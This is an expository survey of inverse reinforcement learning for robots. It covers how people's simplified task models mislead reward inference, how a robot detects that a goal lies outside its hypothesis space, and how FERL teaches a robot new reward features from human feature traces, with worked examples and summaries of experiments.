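Even a person who plans far ahead can act oddly if her mental model of the task leaves something out. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who stands in a bike lane while waiting to cross a busy road. She may not know it is a bike lane. An observer who assumes she does might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

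Standard IRL is open to the same mistake, because it judges the person's actions by the robot's own model of the task.

### What people leave out

A *construal* is the simplified model of a task that a person uses to plan. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a selection of causes and effects. For example, someone pulling a coffee table across a living room may think about how the table will move but not about the couch behind her. Her plan works in her construal, which leaves out the couch, but when she follows it she backs into the couch.

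Their theory, *value-guided construal*, gives each construal c a value:

value(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here π_c is the plan that would be best if the construal were accurate, U(π_c) is how well that plan does in the real task, and |c| is the number of effects the person has to keep in mind. The theory predicts that people leave out a detail when the effort of keeping it in mind outweighs the improvement in the result. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver overtaking on a motorway, who should represent the car ahead and the car in the passing lane but can ignore one parked at the roadside.

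Ho and colleagues tested the theory with mazes. In the first experiment, 161 people each steered a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They were generally more aware of the obstacles that, according to the theory, they should represent. Another experiment included obstacles that mattered for planning but lay far from the best route, and the theory still predicted which ones people remembered. The theory improved the predictions even after Ho and colleagues accounted for control groups who looked at the same patterns or followed a marked path without planning, so the results weren't just a matter of what people had seen or passed.

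How people arrive at their construals is less clear. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out that finding the exact best construal would require planning with the full model, so it would take more work than not simplifying at all. They propose that people imagine moving along a route and add objects to their mental model only as they become relevant. Suppose two routes to the sink look equally good, but an open oven door blocks one of them further on. Value-guided construal predicts that everyone will represent the door, while Chen and colleagues predict that only people who start by imagining the blocked route will.

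A re-analysis of all nine maze experiments compared the new model with value-guided construal. In two of the experiments, people had to uncover hidden obstacles with a mouse, and the new model's predictions correlated with their choices at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. In a memory experiment, the two models' correlations were similar, at 0.95 and 0.93. A robot could therefore use at least two theories to guess what a person has overlooked.

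### Adding a construal to IRL

Rane and colleagues start from the Bayesian version of IRL, which applies Bayes' rule to candidate rewards instead of goals. Let ζ be the path the robot observes, R a candidate reward, and T the true *dynamics*, meaning the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state. The likelihood of the path is

P(ζ | R) = the product, over all steps, of π_{R,T}(a | s)

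where π_{R,T} is the noisily rational policy of someone who wants R and plans with T. To allow for a construal, they replace T with the dynamics the person has in mind, T̃:

P(ζ | R, T̃) = the product, over all steps, of π_{R,T̃}(a | s)

The robot knows neither R nor T̃, so it infers them together:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

The robot calculates the probability of a reward on its own by summing over all the construals. The person still acts in the real world, and T̃ affects only how she chooses her actions.

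*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2017 model by Baker and others of people who act on false beliefs. Rane and colleagues later applied the idea to the concepts a person uses to simplify a task.

### A counter with a flap

Suppose a counter (#) divides the kitchen, and a person (P) is carrying a mug to the sink (S). The counter has a hinged flap (F) that looks like the rest of it when closed.

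```
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  #  .  .
P  .  F  .  S
.  .  #  .  .
```

The route through the flap takes four steps and the way round takes eight. The person goes round. The robot knows about the flap and considers two possible rewards. Under the first, she only wants to take as few steps as possible. Under the second, she also dislikes the flap as much as eight extra steps, so the short route is as bad for her as 12 steps. The robot gives this second reward a prior probability of 0.1.

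For simplicity, we can model this as a single noisy choice between two routes, with β = 1. If she knows about the flap, the probability that she goes round is 0.018 if she only minds the steps and 0.982 if she dislikes the flap. When a robot that ignores construals sees her go round, it therefore raises its probability that she dislikes the flap from 0.1 to 0.86.

Now suppose the robot allows a 0.3 chance that she hasn't noticed the flap, regardless of her goal. If she hasn't noticed it, she is certain to go round.

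| What she wants | The flap | Prior | Probability of going round | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest steps | Noticed | 0.63 | 0.018 | 0.03 |
| Fewest steps | Missed | 0.27 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Fewest steps, and dislikes the flap | Noticed | 0.07 | 0.982 | 0.18 |
| Fewest steps, and dislikes the flap | Missed | 0.03 | 1 | 0.08 |

The probability that she dislikes the flap is now only 0.26, and the probability that she missed it is 0.79. The first robot would carry every mug the long way round and have no reason to mention the flap, while the second has good reason to point it out.

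The answer depends heavily on the 0.3, which is an invented number. Value-guided construal would give a far smaller number. If the person already has the counter in mind, the theory subtracts 1 for adding the flap, but the flap saves her four steps, so she gains 3. With the noise setting that Ho and colleagues used for their advance predictions, the odds against her leaving it out are about ten trillion to one, and a robot with that prior would be back at 0.86. In its basic form, the theory mostly predicts omissions that make little difference to what people do, whereas IRL goes wrong when an omission changes what they do. Omissions that change behavior need another explanation, such as habit or never having heard of the flap. Banerjee and colleagues add a bias term to the theory to account for them. For example, a driver from southern California may have learned to pay little attention to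 ice.

### The notch experiments

Rane and colleagues used a similar puzzle with a pink goal and a yellow goal. The obstacles are blue blocks, each three squares by three, and some have light-blue squares, or *notches*, that a person can walk through. Someone who hasn't understood the notches treats each block as solid. In the paper's story, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she doesn't realise the building is unlocked, she buys her coffee at the fast-food restaurant.

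The simulated walkers preferred either pink or yellow, and either understood notches or didn't. Each of these four kinds of walker was simulated in three mazes. One IRL learner inferred only the reward, and another inferred the reward and the construal together. Both learners did about equally well when the walker understood notches. The hard case was a walker who preferred pink but didn't understand notches, and reached pink in only one of the three mazes. The joint learner correctly inferred that she preferred pink, while the reward-only learner was confident that she preferred yellow.

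They then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked them, true or false, whether each walker realised she could walk through notches and whether she preferred the pink goal. The table shows how many answered the preference question correctly.

| Walker | Correct about the preference |
|---|---|
| Understands notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Does not understand notches, prefers pink | 70% |
| Understands notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
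| Does not understand notches, prefers yellow | 98% |

When the walker did not understand notches, 70% of participants said she preferred pink if she actually preferred it, and only 2% said so if she did not prefer it. Rane, Ho and colleagues (2024) report in the peer-reviewed version of the paper that this difference is statistically significant. People's answers about preferences correlated at 0.97 with the joint learner's and at 0.76 with the reward-only learner's, but each correlation is based on only four scenarios.

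The instructions also gave participants a lot of help. They told participants that notches are hard to see and that walkers might not be paying attention to them. They also explained that a walker always picks her favourite goal if she thinks she can reach it, and that the pink goal may seem out of reach to someone who overlooks the notches. The study therefore shows that most people can reason about a construal once someone describes it to them, though 30% still got the hard case wrong. It provides little evidence that people would come up with the construal themselves. The human study does not appear to have a published replication.

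### How large the loss can be

To show how much harm ignoring construals could do, Rane and colleagues borrow a theorem from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*:

loss ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × d

The loss is the difference in total discounted reward, on the real task, between what the robot learns with and without the mismatch. R_max is the size of the largest reward. The mismatch d is the largest sum, for any state and action, of the absolute differences between T and T̃ in the probability of each next state. It ranges from 0 to 2.

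The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a reward that depends only on the state. It also assumes that the robot uses a version of maximum entropy IRL and matches exactly how often the expert visits each state. The theorem's expert acts in an environment with different dynamics from the robot's, like a driver who demonstrates in another car, whereas a person with a construal acts in the robot's environment and only plans with different dynamics. This difference doesn't matter for the person at the counter, because she never tries the one square where the two models disagree, but it does matter for a driver who overlooks ice, because the real ice makes her skid. The theorem also compares the robot with one that learned from an expert with the right dynamics. Rane and colleagues instead compare it with a robot that models the construal, and they don't prove that the result still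 holds.

The bound is also very loose for the kind of mistake they study. The real flap always lets the person through and the imagined one never does, so d is 2. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound on the loss is 180. But every policy's total reward lies between −10 and 10, so two policies can't differ by more than 20. Both papers call the bound tight. In the example Viano and colleagues offer as support, the loss grows in proportion to d, but at γ = 0.9 it is only a tenth of the bound.

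Skalse and Abate (2024) give a better theoretical reason for concern in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They concluded that even a very mild error in a learner's model of how rewards lead to behaviour can make the reward it infers very wrong.

### Ignorance or an unusual preference?

A person who hasn't noticed the flap and a person who can't stand it take the same route round the counter. This ambiguity adds to those in the reward itself, and watching the same trip again won't remove it. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner cannot recover both a reward and a model of behaviour from a single data set if its only guide is a preference for simple explanations.

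Watching the person in different situations can help the robot tell dislike from ignorance. If boxes on the floor made the way round 20 steps longer instead of four, someone who dislikes the flap as much as walking eight extra steps would start using it, while someone who hasn't noticed it would still go round. A strong enough dislike would still look like ignorance. The joint learner in the notch experiments relied on a similar contrast, because in one maze the walker could and did reach the pink goal without using a notch.

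An observer can sometimes infer both what a person knows and what she wants from a single walk. In an example from *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), Alice walks past a Korean and a Lebanese food truck to reach a Mexican one, so she evidently knows the Mexican truck is there and prefers it.

The robot could also tell the person about the flap. If she uses it on her next trip, the probability that she dislikes it falls from 0.26 to below 0.01. If she goes round again, that probability rises to 0.95, assuming she heard and believed the robot.

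The robot can also learn the person's beliefs from tasks where it already knows the goal. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) did this in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The beliefs they inferred about the controls explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did, and a program could use them to work out where a player was trying to go. With only one known task, however, the actions can be explained just as well by the absurd belief that every action leads straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues avoided this by using several tasks or by assuming that the player's beliefs were close to reality. They found that learning the beliefs without knowing the rewards was usually too hard.

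It may also be possible to tell the two apart when no plausible preference would produce the behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a driver who tends to overlook ice and who crosses two icy gaps between traffic cones about equally often. They gave an IRL learner the true reward and let it add a bonus for driving on ice between cones and adjust for noise and discounting. The best-fitting model predicted a driver who used the first gap, largely avoided the second and sometimes failed to reach the goal. But the learner had to give both gaps the same bonus, and it might have matched the driver better with a separate bonus for each.

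Banerjee and colleagues' own method infers what a driver tends to overlook. It recovered most of the biases of 1,000 simulated drivers in this small world, but had trouble with a bias towards ignoring parked cars, because hitting one is so bad that drivers pay attention to them anyway. It also worked for 215 simulated drivers in ten scenes from real traffic, with about 12 minutes of driving from each. However, they gave it the true reward, so it never had to distinguish overlooking something from not caring about it. They leave to future work inferring the reward and the biases together, as well as testing the method on human drivers.

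### Construals the robot can represent

In all this work, the robot picks from construals it can already describe. Rane and colleagues programmed in just two, one with notches and one without, and say that such a simple model would clearly be insufficient in real settings. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018), which infers an animal's beliefs from how it searches for food, has the same restriction. It can test whether the animal wrongly believes that two food sources are linked, but only if the researchers included that possibility in the set of models.

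The robot at the counter knew about the flap and had to consider that the person might not. Allowing for construals can produce a new mistake if the person has a concept that the robot lacks. Suppose she knows about the flap but goes round because somebody has just mopped the floor behind it, and the robot has no concept of a wet floor. The robot will still assign a probability of 0.79 to her having missed the flap. If it tells her about the flap and she goes round again, it will become 95% sure that she dislikes the flap and will carry her mugs the long way round even when the floor is dry.

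## What does a robot infer when the goal is outside its ontology, and can it tell?

A robot with no concept of a wet floor can become 95% sure that a person dislikes a flap in the counter. This can happen because Bayes' rule divides a total probability of 1 among the candidate explanations on the robot's list, even if all of them are wrong.

### Two poor explanations

Suppose the robot is carrying a mug over the open laptop and the person pushes its arm away, moving the mug sideways and slightly down. The robot has no feature for distance from the laptop. It considers two rewards, one for taking a short path and one for staying low, and gives each a probability of 0.5. The push has a likelihood of 0.001 under "short path" and 0.01 under "stay low", so even someone who wanted the mug kept low would push like this only about once in a hundred corrections.

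P(stay low | push) = (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 0.5) ≈ 0.91

The robot is now 91% sure that it should stay low. With equal priors, only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters, so the robot would be equally sure if they were 0.05 and 0.5, or one in ten million and one in a million. A second push of the same kind raises the probability to 99%. The robot will then carry mugs closer to the table, so they will be closer to the laptop when they pass over it.

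Tracking uncertainty does not tell a robot that a goal is outside its ontology. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that even methods with a full probability distribution over rewards estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is.

### More evidence can make it worse

One might hope that the robot would notice its mistake after enough corrections. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, showed that the posterior instead concentrates near the hypotheses closest to the truth. They measure closeness by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which for a hypothesis h is

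KL(h) = average of log [ P_true(data) / P(data | h) ]

where the average is over data from the true source. The divergence is zero only if h predicts the data exactly as well as the truth does. The winning hypothesis needs a smaller divergence than its rivals, but it can still be a long way from the truth.

For example, suppose the person pushes the mug away from the laptop 20 times and doesn't care about its height. By chance, 12 pushes go slightly down and 8 go slightly up. The robot compares two hypotheses, "stay low" and "stay high", each of which predicts that 90% of pushes will go in its direction. Every downward push multiplies the odds of "stay low" by 9, and every upward push divides them by 9. The final odds are 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, so the robot assigns "stay low" a probability of 99.98%. But if that were her goal, only about 2 of the 20 pushes should have gone up, and 8 or more would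 go up in only about one in 2,400 sets of 20 pushes. The robot could detect this mismatch by checking how well "stay low" fits the pushes on its own, but comparing the two hypotheses doesn't include that check.

If she pushed up and down equally often in the long run, the two hypotheses would be equally close to the truth and the robot would never settle on one, though it would usually be very confident in one or the other. After 100 pushes, the two counts differ by about eight on average, and a difference of eight gives odds of more than 40 million to 1.

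The theorem assumes that the data are independent samples from one fixed source. Corrections generally aren't, because the robot changes its path after a push and the person then pushes differently. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which concentration needs further assumptions, and offers a preliminary extension to data whose source changes.

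According to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a posterior from a wrong model remains valid for someone who accepts the criterion it optimises. That criterion scores hypotheses by the log of the probability they gave to what happened. However, the reward with the best score may be a bad guide to carrying mugs.

Goal-recognition methods can be overconfident even when the true goal is on their list of candidate goals. Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, tested several methods on simulated robots, pedestrians and vehicles. Older methods tended to settle on one goal, or become too confident, while the route so far still fitted several. Their method, which learns what routes to different goals look like, kept several goals open at that stage. But it assumes the true goal is on the list and has no "none of these" option. If it spreads its probability over several goals,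 the true goal may be missing from the list, or it may be too early to tell which goal is right.

### Adding "something else"

The robot can also consider a third hypothesis, "something else", with a prior of 0.1, leaving 0.45 for each of the other two. If the robot sorts pushes into 20 kinds by direction and strength, and "something else" makes them all equally likely, then each kind has a likelihood of 0.05 under this hypothesis.

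| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the push | After one push | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short path | 0.45 | 0.001 | 5% | 0.2% |
| Stay low | 0.45 | 0.01 | 45% | 15% |
| Something else | 0.10 | 0.05 | 50% | 85% |

The second push now makes the robot doubt its list, where before it made the robot more certain of "stay low".

The result depends on the 0.05. If the designer had allowed for 200 kinds of push, most of which nobody would ever make, each would have a likelihood of 0.005 under "something else". The probability of "something else" would then be only 9% after the first push and 5% after the second. "Something else" also doesn't specify where the mug should go, so the robot can use it to decide whether to trust its list but not to plan a path.

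### Treating β as unknown

In the noisily rational model, a person with β = 0 pushes at random, so all 20 kinds of push are equally likely, just as they are under "something else". A robot can therefore get the same effect as including "something else" by estimating β along with the reward. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses this estimate to detect missing concepts.

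Suppose the robot assigns a prior probability of 0.1 to β = 0 and 0.9 to its usual β. If β = 0, the push is random and gives no evidence for either reward, so the probability assigned to β = 0 stays evenly split between the two rewards.

| | After one push | After two |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "stay low", β fixed | 91% | 99% |
| Probability of "stay low", β estimated | 70% | 58% |

With β estimated, the robot learns less from the first push, and the second takes it back towards 50%.

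For full demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues combined nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100, with 19 sets of feature weights. They fixed the overall size of the weights to make the values of β comparable. If the most probable β is below a chosen threshold for every set of weights, the robot concludes that it cannot explain the demonstration.

This calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing the arm. For corrections, Bobu and colleagues first estimate β from how efficient the push was:

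β̂ = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

Here u is the push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, k is the dimension of the push, and λ is how much the person minds effort. Suppose the robot's only feature is height and someone pushes with 3 units of force downwards and 4 sideways. Then |u|² is 25. Pushing straight down with 3 units would have changed the height by the same amount, so |u*|² is 9 and the difference is 16. With only 1 unit of sideways force, the difference would be 1 and β̂ would be 16 times larger. A lot of apparently wasted effort suggests that the person was trying to change something the robot has no feature for.

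The robot uses β̂ and a set of labelled example pushes to estimate the probability p that its features explain the correction. It then updates each weight:

new weight = old weight − α × p × (change in the feature)

The weights are penalties, so a push that lowers the mug increases the penalty on height. The number α sets how fast the robot learns. The robot learns from the push as usual if p is 1 and ignores it if p is 0.

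### Tests on a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues first asked 12 people to guide a robot arm, which held a cup of coffee, from a cupboard shelf past a laptop to just above a table. The robot's features were efficiency, height above the table and distance from the laptop. When people were avoiding the laptop, the robot inferred a high β for the correct weights from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they were keeping the cup away from their own bodies, a goal for which the robot had no feature, β was low for every set of weights. Combining all 12 demonstrations made the low values even more probable.

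Another 12 people each pushed the arm once to correct a particular feature. The estimated β was significantly higher when the robot had that feature (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still noticeably changed the robot's other features, so a robot that learned from every push would have made false inferences about them.

In the final study, 12 people corrected a robot that either estimated β or kept it fixed. In two tasks the robot carried a cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in one task of each pair and lacked it in the other. When it lacked the feature, estimating β kept its behaviour significantly closer to the intended behaviour (p = 0.001), and its weights changed less. When it had the feature, neither measure differed significantly.

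Participants also noticed less unintended learning when the robot estimated β, but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. That makes sense because ignoring a push meant to correct the cup's angle protects the other weights but doesn't straighten the cup.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. The labelled pushes were about height, distance from the person and the cup's angle, and the final study tested two of these, height and angle. A robot in someone's home would have no labelled pushes about the concept it lacks. A study of 12 people is also too small to show that estimating β does no harm when the robot already has the right feature.

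### Clumsy people and lucky fits

A low β can also mean that the person is clumsy or inattentive, which is what β was meant to measure. Someone who walks round the counter because she hasn't noticed the flap may get a low β even if the robot has every concept it needs. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing reward from a wrong model of how people act.

One of their tests produced a milder version of this problem. They asked people to keep the cup close to the table. The robot had a feature for this, but it added up the cup's height along the whole path, so the ideal demonstration dropped straight to the table and then slid along just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually instead. The robot could not confidently infer what they wanted from a single demonstration, but it inferred it correctly from all 12 together.

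Looking for a pattern in repeated corrections can help a robot tell clumsiness from a missing concept. Suppose there are 20 kinds of push, and a clumsy person makes each equally often. A person with a wish the robot can't express might start with any of them, but then repeats the same kind half the time. The first push doesn't help distinguish the two. A second push of the same kind favours a missing concept by 10 to 1, and a third in a row makes it 100 to 1. These numbers are invented, and people can also be clumsy in consistent ways, for example if they can only reach the robot's arm from one side.

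The opposite mistake happens when a wrong hypothesis fits the demonstration well. Bobu and colleagues had people keep the cup away from their bodies again, but from a different starting position. Some of their paths also stayed far from the laptop. From one such demonstration, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was avoiding the laptop, and it had no sign that a feature was missing.

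The more hypotheses a robot has, the more likely it is that one of them will fit the person's behavior by coincidence. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fundamental problem and say the robot needs more varied data. For example, if the laptop always stands at the right-hand end of the counter, "keep left" may explain every detour around it. The robot can find out that this explanation is wrong once somebody moves the laptop.

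### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work on goal inference still starts from a closed list of possible goals. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) covers people who switch goals partway through a task, but gives the robot a complete list of the goals they might have. *GRAIL* (2026) describes a known, closed set of goals as the standard assumption in much of goal recognition, and says that goals outside the set require extra tools such as novelty detection. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), the list can change over time, but the robot still considers only the goals currently on it.

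Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, detect a different gap, where the robot has a feature but people have taught it badly. Suppose someone demonstrates how to carry a mug and passes a laptop at a different distance each time. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on keeping the mug upright. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β, and the likelihood depends only on that β multiplied by the feature's weight. The robot therefore cannot tell from the demonstrations whether she doesn't care about a feature or wasn't attending to it.

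The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares the result with simulations in which a demonstrator either attended to the feature or ignored it. It then tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. In simulation, this worked better than asking about random features.

Merker and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people and a real arm. When the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the whole range of rewards among the test paths. The reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when it showed its current behaviour. However, the robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test the detector. Most of the advantage came from giving the named feature extra weight in the new demonstrations. When they applied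 that weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot asks people to choose between two paths that differ in the doubtful features. After five questions in simulation, it did 13.0% better on average than standard preference learning, and the largest gain in any setting was 30.8%. In the study with 12 people, the robot was again given the correct diagnosis.

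Both methods check only features that the robot already has. A robot with no feature for distance from the laptop cannot measure how much that distance varies. These methods therefore do not replace the 2020 test of overall fit when a concept is missing altogether.

### What each mistake costs

If the robot doesn't detect that the goal is outside its ontology, it learns something false and may act on it later when nobody is watching. In an example from Bobu and colleagues, a person pushed a robot to keep a mug upright, but the robot could represent only height. With β fixed, the robot kept changing the weight on height, and its path began to oscillate.

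A false alarm wastes the person's effort, because the robot ignores a good correction or asks a needless question. It can also erase some of what the robot had learned. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, a robot that wrongly flags a well-taught feature resets its estimate of that feature's weight to zero, and does worse until it has enough answers to rebuild the estimate.

The robot can weigh the trouble of asking against the harm of a false lesson. If a question causes the person 1 unit of trouble, a false lesson causes 5, and asking prevents the false lesson, the robot should ask whenever the probability of "something else" is above 0.2. In the laptop example, it should ask after the first push. A robot with a closed list always gives "something else" a probability of zero, so by this rule it never asks, however harmful the mistake would be.

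The best response also depends on the task. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot handling an object together with a person should stop and ask, while one doing its own task nearby might ignore the push. Ignoring the push makes sense only if the original plan is acceptable. A robot holding coffee over a laptop should at least stop. It could also hand control back to the person or try to learn the missing feature.

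If the robot asks the person what she wants, the wording of the question matters. "Should I take a short path or stay low?" offers two wrong answers when she cares about distance from the laptop. *PACT* (2026), which studies when household robots should ask for help, includes simple baselines that ask "What is your true intent?", within a daily limit on questions, when no inferred intent is reliable enough to act on. An open question lets her say "keep it away from the laptop", but a robot that can weight only height and path length still has no feature for that distance.

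## How can a robot learn a missing feature and add it to its reward?

A person who wants the mug kept away from her laptop can show the robot by moving its arm. Bobu and colleagues developed an algorithm that learns from such movements in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL). The robot prompts her to move its hand from places too close to the laptop to places far enough away. It trains a neural network on these movements to measure closeness, and adds the network's output to its reward as a new feature.

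### Feature traces

Suppose the robot has no feature for distance from the laptop when the person pushes its arm away. If its estimate of β is too low, meaning that its existing features don't explain the push well, it asks her for *feature traces*.

A feature trace is a movement along which the feature gets steadily weaker. To teach a robot the feature "closeness to a laptop", a person puts the robot's hand over the middle of the laptop and moves it outwards until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in several directions and from several heights.

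Moving the arm away from the laptop is much easier for her than scoring individual positions for closeness. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) explain in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that the robot would need a very large number of scores, and that people are unreliable at quantifying their preferences.

### Training the network

The network takes the raw state s, which includes the positions of the arm's joints and the laptop, and outputs a number φ(s). It should be high when the arm is above the laptop and low when the arm is far away from it. For any two states on the same trace, the earlier one should have the higher value. A trace of 40 states contains 780 such pairs, so ten traces give 7,800, although many of the pairs are nearly identical.

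FERL turns the network's outputs into a probability that state s has more of the feature than state s′:

P(s > s′) = exp(φ(s)) / [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))]

This has the same form as the noisily rational model and tolerates mistakes in a similar way. If her hand drifts back towards the laptop for a moment, a few pairs will be in the wrong order, but the others will usually outweigh them.

The order within each trace does not make different traces agree with each other. One could start at 0.9 and another at 0.4, even though both start directly above the laptop. FERL therefore also pairs the starting states of different traces with each other, and likewise the final states, and trains the network to give both states in such a pair the same value. The *loss*, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is

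L = − Σ log P(s > s′) − ½ Σ [log P(s > s′) + log P(s′ > s)]

The first sum is over ordered pairs, and the second is over pairs whose values should be equal. Suppose the network gives 0.8 to a state above the laptop and 0.3 to a later state on the same trace. Then P is 0.62 and the pair adds 0.47 to the loss. If the values were swapped, P would be 0.38 and the pair would add 0.97. A pair whose values should be equal adds 0.69 if they are equal and 0.72 if they differ by 0.5. Ten traces give only 90 of these equal-value pairs, so Bobu and colleagues repeated each one five times and multiplied its loss by ten to keep the ordered pairs from dominating the loss.

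Each pair shows which of two states is closer to the laptop, but not how much closer. Whether a mug halfway out gets a value of 0.5 or 0.7 depends more on the loss function and the network than on anything the person has shown. That value can affect how wide a detour the robot later makes.

### From the feature to the reward

The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of 0, so at first its behaviour does not change. It then returns to the push it couldn't explain and works out how its whole planned path would have looked if the push had bent it smoothly. It updates the weight as it would after any other correction, using the difference in total closeness to the laptop between the planned and pushed paths. If closeness adds up to 6 on the planned path and 2 on the pushed path, and the learning rate α is 0.5, the new weight is 0 − 0.5 × (2 − 6) = 2. The robot now penalises being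 close to the laptop and plans a new path.

The traces teach the robot only what closeness to the laptop is, so the same traces would work for someone who wanted the mug near it. The robot learns from the push whether closeness is good or bad. In the experiments, it updated only the weight of the feature that changed most, on the grounds that people find it easier to correct one thing at a time. A push that also goes slightly downwards therefore does not teach it to stay low.

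### Tests on a seven-joint arm

Bobu and colleagues tested six features on a real arm with seven joints:

- height above the table
- whether the cup was upright
- closeness to a laptop in a fixed position
- closeness to a laptop that could be in different positions
- closeness to a person, with a wider zone in front than at the sides
- being above either of two objects or, less seriously, between them

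Someone who knew the algorithm recorded 20 traces for each feature, or 40 for the movable laptop and the pair of objects. The researchers trained networks on random subsets of these traces and tested them on 10,000 states from across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. The errors were much smaller than those of an untrained network and mostly fell with more traces. According to the 2022 paper, four traces were enough for the table and the fixed laptop. With ten traces, the network learned only the rough shape of the two-object feature. Some traces for that feature also needed ratings of its strength at the start and end.

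*Deep IRL* is a better comparison than an untrained network, which is easy to beat. It trains a neural network to compute a reward from the raw state, using demonstrations of the whole task. The network has to discover the features while also learning how to combine them. Bobu and colleagues gave it the features the robot already had and demonstrations chosen to be informative. The demonstrations also averaged 61 states, compared with 39 for the traces (31 in the 2022 paper).

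In each of three tasks, the robot lacked one feature: the laptop, the table or the person. FERL's reward was closer to the true one than deep IRL's for every number of traces or demonstrations, up to ten. FERL's error fell steadily with more traces, while deep IRL's showed no steady fall with more demonstrations and depended more on which ones it received. When the robot planned paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions, FERL's paths also scored significantly better under the true reward.

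These are good results for an expert teacher, but the experts also helped by choosing the network's inputs. The network learned poorly when it received both the positions and the orientation of the robot's hand, so the researchers gave it only the one the feature depended on.

### Twelve new teachers

The researchers then asked 12 people who did not know FERL to teach the features for the table, the laptop and the person. Because of the COVID pandemic, participants moved a simulated arm with a mouse. They first practised on another feature and saw a picture of what the robot had learned, then gave ten traces for each of the three features.

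Their features were much better than those of an untrained network and not significantly worse than an expert's (p = 0.096), but a test with only 12 people doesn't show that they were equally good. When the robot added one of these features to its reward using an expert's correction, the reward was still better than the one deep IRL learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

Several participants said they knew which traces to give but found the mouse frustrating, so they might have taught better features with a real robot arm. But all 12 had technical backgrounds. The researchers also told them which features to teach, so the study did not test whether someone who has just pushed a robot away can work out which feature the robot is missing.

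### Why traces can work better than demonstrations

Someone who demonstrates how to carry a mug past a laptop never puts it above the laptop, so the demonstrations contain no examples of the states that matter most. A network trained on them has to extrapolate how bad those states are. A feature trace, by contrast, starts with the mug above the laptop.

Demonstrations also mix several wishes. Suppose the person passes 20 centimetres from the laptop on her way to the sink. She may be happy with that distance, or she may have wanted more room but not enough to take a longer route. In a trace she isn't trying to get anywhere, so she can keep moving until the distance suits her. A trace also orders every pair of states on it, whereas a demonstration is evidence about the total reward of a path. Bobu and colleagues offer these as possible reasons for their results but did not test them separately.

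The advantage depends on good traces and on a reward complicated enough to need them. The 2022 extension tested both conditions with a robot that started with no features. The person taught each feature with its own set of traces, then gave a few demonstrations of the whole task. The robot learned the feature weights from these demonstrations by maximum entropy IRL. The three tasks depended on one, two and three features, respectively.

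| Features in the true reward | FERL received up to | Deep IRL received up to |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 10 traces, 1 demonstration | 10 demonstrations |
| Table and laptop | 20 traces, 2 demonstrations | 20 demonstrations |
| Table, laptop and person | 30 traces, 3 demonstrations | 30 demonstrations |

With an expert teacher, FERL learned more accurate rewards overall than deep IRL. In the one-feature task, where only height above the table mattered, deep IRL eventually learned a good reward too, and its paths were just as good. The difference in path quality was not significant over all three tasks, but it became significant when Bobu and colleagues left out the one-feature task.

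The features that the 12 participants had taught no longer gave a reliable advantage when the robot built a whole reward from them. Deep IRL still had expert demonstrations on a real arm, which put FERL at a disadvantage. But errors in separate features can add up, and a wrong feature may be worse than none because the robot uses it in every reward it learns afterward. The survey *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, by Bobu and colleagues, reports that rewards built on learned features had about a third of the error of rewards learned from the raw state, but similar error when the features were noisy.

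### What a trace cannot teach

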